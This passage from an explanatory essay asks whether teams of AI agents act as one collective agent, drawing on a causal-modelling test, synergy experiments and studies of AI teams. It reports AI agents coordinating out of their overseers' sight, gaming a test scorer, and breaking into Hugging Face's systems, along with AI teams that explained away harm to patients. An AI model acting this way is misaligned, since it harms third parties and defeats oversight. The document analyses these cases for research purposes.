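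One of List's reviewers suggested an alternative based on negligence law. Courts often judge whether someone was negligent by comparing what they did with what a reasonable person would have done, without asking about their moral capacities. They could judge an AI system's conduct the same way and make its user pay if it fell short, as employers pay for their employees' mistakes. The system wouldn't have to be a moral agent, and in medicine, for example, its user wouldn't have to pay for harms that no reasonable doctor could have avoided.

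All these schemes require regulators to decide which candidate they are judging. The comment points out that some medical programs keep changing after they are sold, so neither the programmers nor the hospital can track every change. A licence for the trained model would lapse with the first update, but one for the whole system could continue as long as someone kept testing it. A hospital would have to check its program again after any update that might alter the diagnoses, even if the program kept the same name.

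## Whether many AI agents working together act as one

Developers also combine AI systems into teams, so a group that might count as an agent can be made up entirely of programs. In AI research, "agent" usually just means a program that acts by itself to carry out a task. Calling the members agents therefore doesn't settle whether they or the team have goals of their own.

### Predicting a team as if it were one agent

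*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns something close to Dennett's intentional stance into a mathematical test. Under this test, a group counts as a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour correctly by treating its members' combined actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. The test doesn't depend on what happens inside the members, such as whether they think about each other.

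The test uses causal models, which list the things that matter in a situation and how each depends on the others. For a delivery robot, these might be which road it takes, whether that road is clear, and whether the parcel arrives on time. Each has a mechanism, the rule that produces it. The mechanism for the traffic might be that the main road is clear 70 per cent of the time. The mechanism for the robot's choice is its policy, such as always taking the main road.

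Something in the model is an agent with a particular goal if its policy is rational for that goal no matter how we set the other mechanisms. For example, a robot has the goal of arriving on time only if it switches to a better road when roadworks usually block the main one. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly take "rational" to mean having the best expected result, given what everyone else is doing.

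They call an agent non-trivial if it also behaves differently in at least two of these settings. Without this condition, everything would be an agent, because anything maximises a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. Dennett's lectern is an agent only in this trivial sense, because it stays put whatever happens.

To test whether a group acts as one agent, we build a detailed model that includes every member and a simple model that treats the group as a single decision-maker. A rule τ translates outcomes of the detailed model into the terms of the simple one, and a rule ω translates changes to the mechanisms. The simple model is valid if, for every change *y* that ω covers, making ω(*y*) in the simple model gives the same probabilities as making *y* in the detailed model and translating the outcome by τ. The two models must also agree when we change nothing. If the simple model is valid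 and its decision-maker is a non-trivial agent, we can treat the group as a collective agent.

### An actor and a critic

The simplest example in the paper is a common type of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims only to choose actions that get a high prediction from the critic, so neither part aims at the reward itself.

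Suppose a program like this steers the delivery robot and earns a reward whenever the parcel arrives on time. The robot is punctual on 90 per cent of trips when the road is clear and 10 per cent when it is blocked. The main road is clear 70 per cent of the time and the back road 20 per cent. An accurate critic predicts a 66 per cent chance of reward on the main road (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) and 26 per cent on the back road, so the actor takes the main road. We can then change the traffic or the reward and see how the program responds.

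| Situation | Prediction for main road | Prediction for back road | Actor's choice | Choice of a single agent that wants the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 66% | 26% | Main | Main |
| Roadworks leave the main road clear only 10% of the time | 18% | 26% | Back | Back |
| The owner rewards late arrival instead | 34% | 74% | Back | Back |

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model is right for all settings of the traffic and the reward. So the actor and critic together form an agent that wants the reward, although neither wants it separately. This explains a result that had puzzled researchers. An existing method for finding incentives suggested that neither part had a reason to influence the state of the world, such as whether the road is clear, although the program as a whole seemed to have one.

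The result depends on the critic updating its predictions. If an engineer stopped the updates before the roadworks began, the actor would keep taking the main road, and we could no longer predict the program's behavior by assuming that it wanted the reward.

### When the test rules out a collective agent

Two agents with the same goal can fail the test. Suppose two robots have to carry a sofa out of a house, and each chooses a door without consulting the other. They score 2 points if both go to the front door, 1 if both go to the back, and nothing if they go to different doors. If each expects the other to go to the back, neither can do better by going to the front alone. Both outcomes in which the robots choose the same door are therefore stable, including the one with the lower score.

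A single agent controlling both robots would always choose the front door, so the simple model allows only one outcome. The detailed model allows two, so the robots aren't a collective agent. If each robot assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, both would choose the front door and they would be a collective agent. Whether two AI systems with a shared goal act as one can depend on how they reason about each other.

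Jørgensen and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its members ever changes its policy in response to changes elsewhere. This holds as long as the simple model keeps all the information that the group acts on, and every change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. For example, the office that looks everything up in a binder gives different answers to different requests, but nobody rewrites the binder when the world changes, so a group of a hundred such offices wouldn't be a non-trivial agent either.

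Real groups will rarely match a simple model exactly, so we may want to know how close they come. The researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. The researchers then changed how much the citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. The table compares the errors in these predictions with the errors from assuming that nothing would change.

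| How each country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Median voting does well partly because pollution levels lie on a single scale from low to high, which avoids the cycles that Condorcet found. With a random dictator, treating the countries as agents was worse than assuming no change. Each dictator has stable preferences, but the country's preferences depend on who gets picked. This result is not a proof, because the researchers tried only one kind of formula for a country's goals, and another might have worked better.

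### What an investigator needs to know

To apply this test to a real team, an investigator needs to know what the team would do if things were different. She usually can't learn this from records of a single run, so she has to change something and run the team again. She also has to decide in advance which programs belong to the group, what its goal might be, what counts as rational, and how to translate changes between the models. If she could choose the translation afterwards, she could make many groups look like agents. Jørgensen and colleagues leave the limits on the translation to case-by-case judgment.

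Their models also describe stable situations and don't naturally cover a group whose members are still learning from each other. They suggest using the test on teams of language models, for example to check whether two AI systems meant to argue against each other have started to collude, but they haven't done this yet.

Passing the test can show that a single-agent description is accurate, but List's argument for realism requires more. Its first premise is that we can't make sense of some groups without treating them as agents. We can predict the delivery program well by following the actor and the critic separately, so we may not need to treat them as one agent.

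### Information that only the group contains

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measures coordination from records alone. To illustrate the idea, suppose a striker and a goalkeeper each choose a side at random for a penalty kick, and the striker scores if and only if they choose different sides. Knowing just one player's choice tells us nothing about whether there will be a goal, but knowing both tells us for certain.

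Synergy is information that we get only by combining sources. Redundancy is information that each source gives us separately, as when two thermometers in a room show the same temperature. Each source may also provide information that no other source does.

Riedl looked for synergy in a guessing game. Ten copies of OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and they win if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate, and they don't know how many of them there are. If the target is 137, some copies have to choose different numbers from others, because ten equal whole numbers always add up to a multiple of 10.

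Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the first, the copies got plain instructions. In the second, each copy also got a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, the copies got personas and were told to think about what the others might guess.

The main measure is whether two copies' current guesses together help to predict their next guesses in a way that neither does alone. Another is how well three copies' guesses predict the group's next error. Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled records, because short records can show apparent synergy by chance.

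| | Plain instructions | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three copies' guesses predict the group's next error | No better than chance | No better than chance | Better than chance |

Copies that thought about the others also took on more distinct roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others. Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a loose collection of copies into an integrated group, but success rates didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. Synergy alone didn't predict success, though it helped when there was also redundancy, which Riedl interprets as a sign that the copies were working towards the same goal.

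Some of the evidence for synergy is also weak. Another test measures whether the group's total error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when the information from each is added up. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed, fewer than the 5 per cent that would pass by luck at the threshold used. Riedl did find highly significant evidence when he combined the results from all the groups.

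The effect of the instructions varied between models. Groups of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash won 60 per cent of games with plain instructions and 71 per cent when told to think about each other. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figure fell from 11 to 5.5 per cent.

Even strong synergy is weaker evidence that agents act as one than a shared goal is. The striker and the goalkeeper produce perfect synergy while wanting opposite things. In Riedl's game, synergy between pairs was most common in the conditions where the groups were least stable. The copies all had the same goal, but only because the prompt gave it to each one, as *Pokémon Red* gave one to each of its players. Riedl also points out that synergy arises in very simple systems, such as the spread of a contagion, and doesn't imply sophisticated thinking.

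### Nine copies with the same instructions

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a team of copies with a shared goal can behave very differently from one copy with more time. They had a manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model, write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000.

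No team could meet both the safety and cost goals in the final test, so the team had to choose between them. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Software written by a team of copies of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than software written by a single copy. For Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, the gap was about 1 point. But on another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the models tested, so we can't predict the gap from capability alone.

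The researchers attributed much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Copies in a team kept to their own part of the software, checked the whole system less often, and were more likely to ignore or explain away any harm they noticed. Having them review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for everyone and make one copy responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it.

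The original teams may still have been collective agents with a different goal, such as saving money. But the same model and instructions weren't enough to make a team behave like one of its members. The team also needed someone to oversee its work as a whole, much as Larkfield needed someone to connect its three warnings.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a far larger group of AI agents formed by accident while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they discovered they could leave each other messages through a service they used to install software.

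OpenAI later let investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

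Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because the specified weakness couldn't be used to break in. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. A general method would help all of them, so dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks worked on the same projects.

One agent became an important coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of the board's total while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other, but they still sometimes came into conflict.

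Much of this work rested on the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they got their answers, which they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym. Within hours of starting the board, they knew how to produce answers that the scorer would accept. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI hadn't set up any check on how the agents got their answers, so they could already have cheated successfully. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out more about how the scorer worked.

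A group agent can have a false belief, just as the World Team's forum could have a plan that rested on a bad analysis. But copies of one model that read the same paper might all make the same mistake independently. In this case the board also helped spread the mistake, because the agent that started the board told the future coordinator that the scorer was strict. To find out how much the board mattered, we would need to know the beliefs of agents that never saw it.

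### One agent, many agents or many copies?

When many AI agents appear to act as one, there are at least three possible explanations. They may form a single collective agent. They may be many agents engaged in joint action, cooperating because each has something to gain. Or they may be copies of one model that respond to the same problem in the same way, and so look more united than they are. More than one of these explanations can be partly true, but we would expect different behavior under each if the situation changed.

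| What we change | One collective agent | Many agents cooperating | Copies responding alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can't read the board | Their work stops fitting together | Their work stops fitting together | Little changes |
| Helping would cost an agent a pass it could have earned | It helps if the group gains more | It often refuses | Its choice doesn't depend on what the group gains |
| The main coordinators disappear | Others take over the same projects | Projects continue where members still benefit | Little changes |

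Xakep's *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026), a Russian news report, says that 93 per cent of the board's discussion was about the 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. So most of the discussion came from agents that were copies of one another and were stuck in the same way.

OpenAI's agents also seem to have had a habit of making message boards. According to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, they left each other notes during training in May and found a new way to communicate after OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July. The July board began when one agent noticed traces of others, which suggests that it rediscovered the idea, rather than that a lasting group survived the rebuild.

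collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki by agents that said they were from OpenAI. The agents shared answers to a web research task. The analysts think these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face, and they are cautious about motives because they could see only the posts, not the agents' reasoning. If different groups of agents keep inventing message boards, the tendency probably belongs to the trained models rather than to any one group.

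But agents took on different jobs because of what other agents had told them, so responding alike can't explain the division of labour. Some risked their own tasks on experiments so that the rest could learn from the results, which no isolated agent could have done. The investigators think the board achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time.

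These risky experiments are also the most striking evidence for a single collective agent. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who saw them as a "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. But many of the agents that volunteered had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up the budget for their tasks. One recruiter told an agent that it had no chance of a valid score anyway, but that its help could save hundreds of others. The evidence for a collective goal would be much stronger if agents regularly gave up a pass they expected to get.

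Mother Jones also mentions an agent that wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, then tried to delay, and apparently had to be persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail. This shows that at least one member was weighing the group's demands against something else. It doesn't count against the group being an agent, because Ana also has to decide whether to accept her company's decision.

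It is hard to tell whether the group depended on its coordinators. As the first major coordinator became less active, others took on more of the work, as we would expect from a group that can survive a change of members. But early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including every one the investigators had identified as a central coordinator of the attack, and activity then fell sharply. This might mean that the group depended on its coordinators, but activity might also have fallen because many ordinary members disappeared at the same time, or because the attack had produced little of use.

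The evidence points more to many agents, whose similarity made it unusually easy to cooperate, than to a single agent. But the group acted more like a single agent than the bathers who formed a human chain did. It had ways to assign new work and settle some conflicts, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects when the attack seemed more promising. "Quasi-agential" seems the right word for the group, as it does for the forum that played Kasparov. The group lasted only a few days, and nobody knows whether it would have kept the same goal if its members had been replaced.

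We could learn more from the causal test, but nobody has been able to apply it. OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident, so the investigators couldn't question it or run the agents again. They also had records only of the agents that used the board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, so they couldn't compare these agents with those that never found it.

If researchers could repeat the incident safely, it would be useful to correct the mistaken belief by giving one agent convincing evidence that the scorer doesn't check how agents get their answers. If the group wanted passing scores, the news should spread, and the agents should abandon the projects that the news made pointless. If they kept trying to fool a check they knew didn't exist, we would have to look for a different goal or give up the idea that the group had one. Cooperating agents might spread the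 news too, so researchers would also have to vary what each agent stood to lose by helping.

Measuring synergy would be much less useful for the message board. The agents there were answering each other's messages, so their behaviour would almost certainly show some coordination beyond chance, whereas Riedl prevented communication partly to see whether coordination could arise without it. The harder question about the message board is what the agents were coordinating for.

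### How reliable is the account?

The investigators warn that their account may make the group look more united than it was. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records and summarise what it found. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They worry that its summaries may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". One copy overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

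The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the board itself. The coordinator's share of the assignments is less certain because it depends on how an AI system classified the messages. The stories about agents sacrificing themselves are the least reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol helped to choose which stories the investigators read, and they couldn't check the full background of each one.

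People could check the coordination directly by following a random sample of assignments to the end and counting how many the recipients completed, ignored, misunderstood or duplicated. If the agents completed most of them and others used the results, the case for an organised group would be much stronger. If most came to nothing, a few impressive examples could have made a busy message board look like a single agent.
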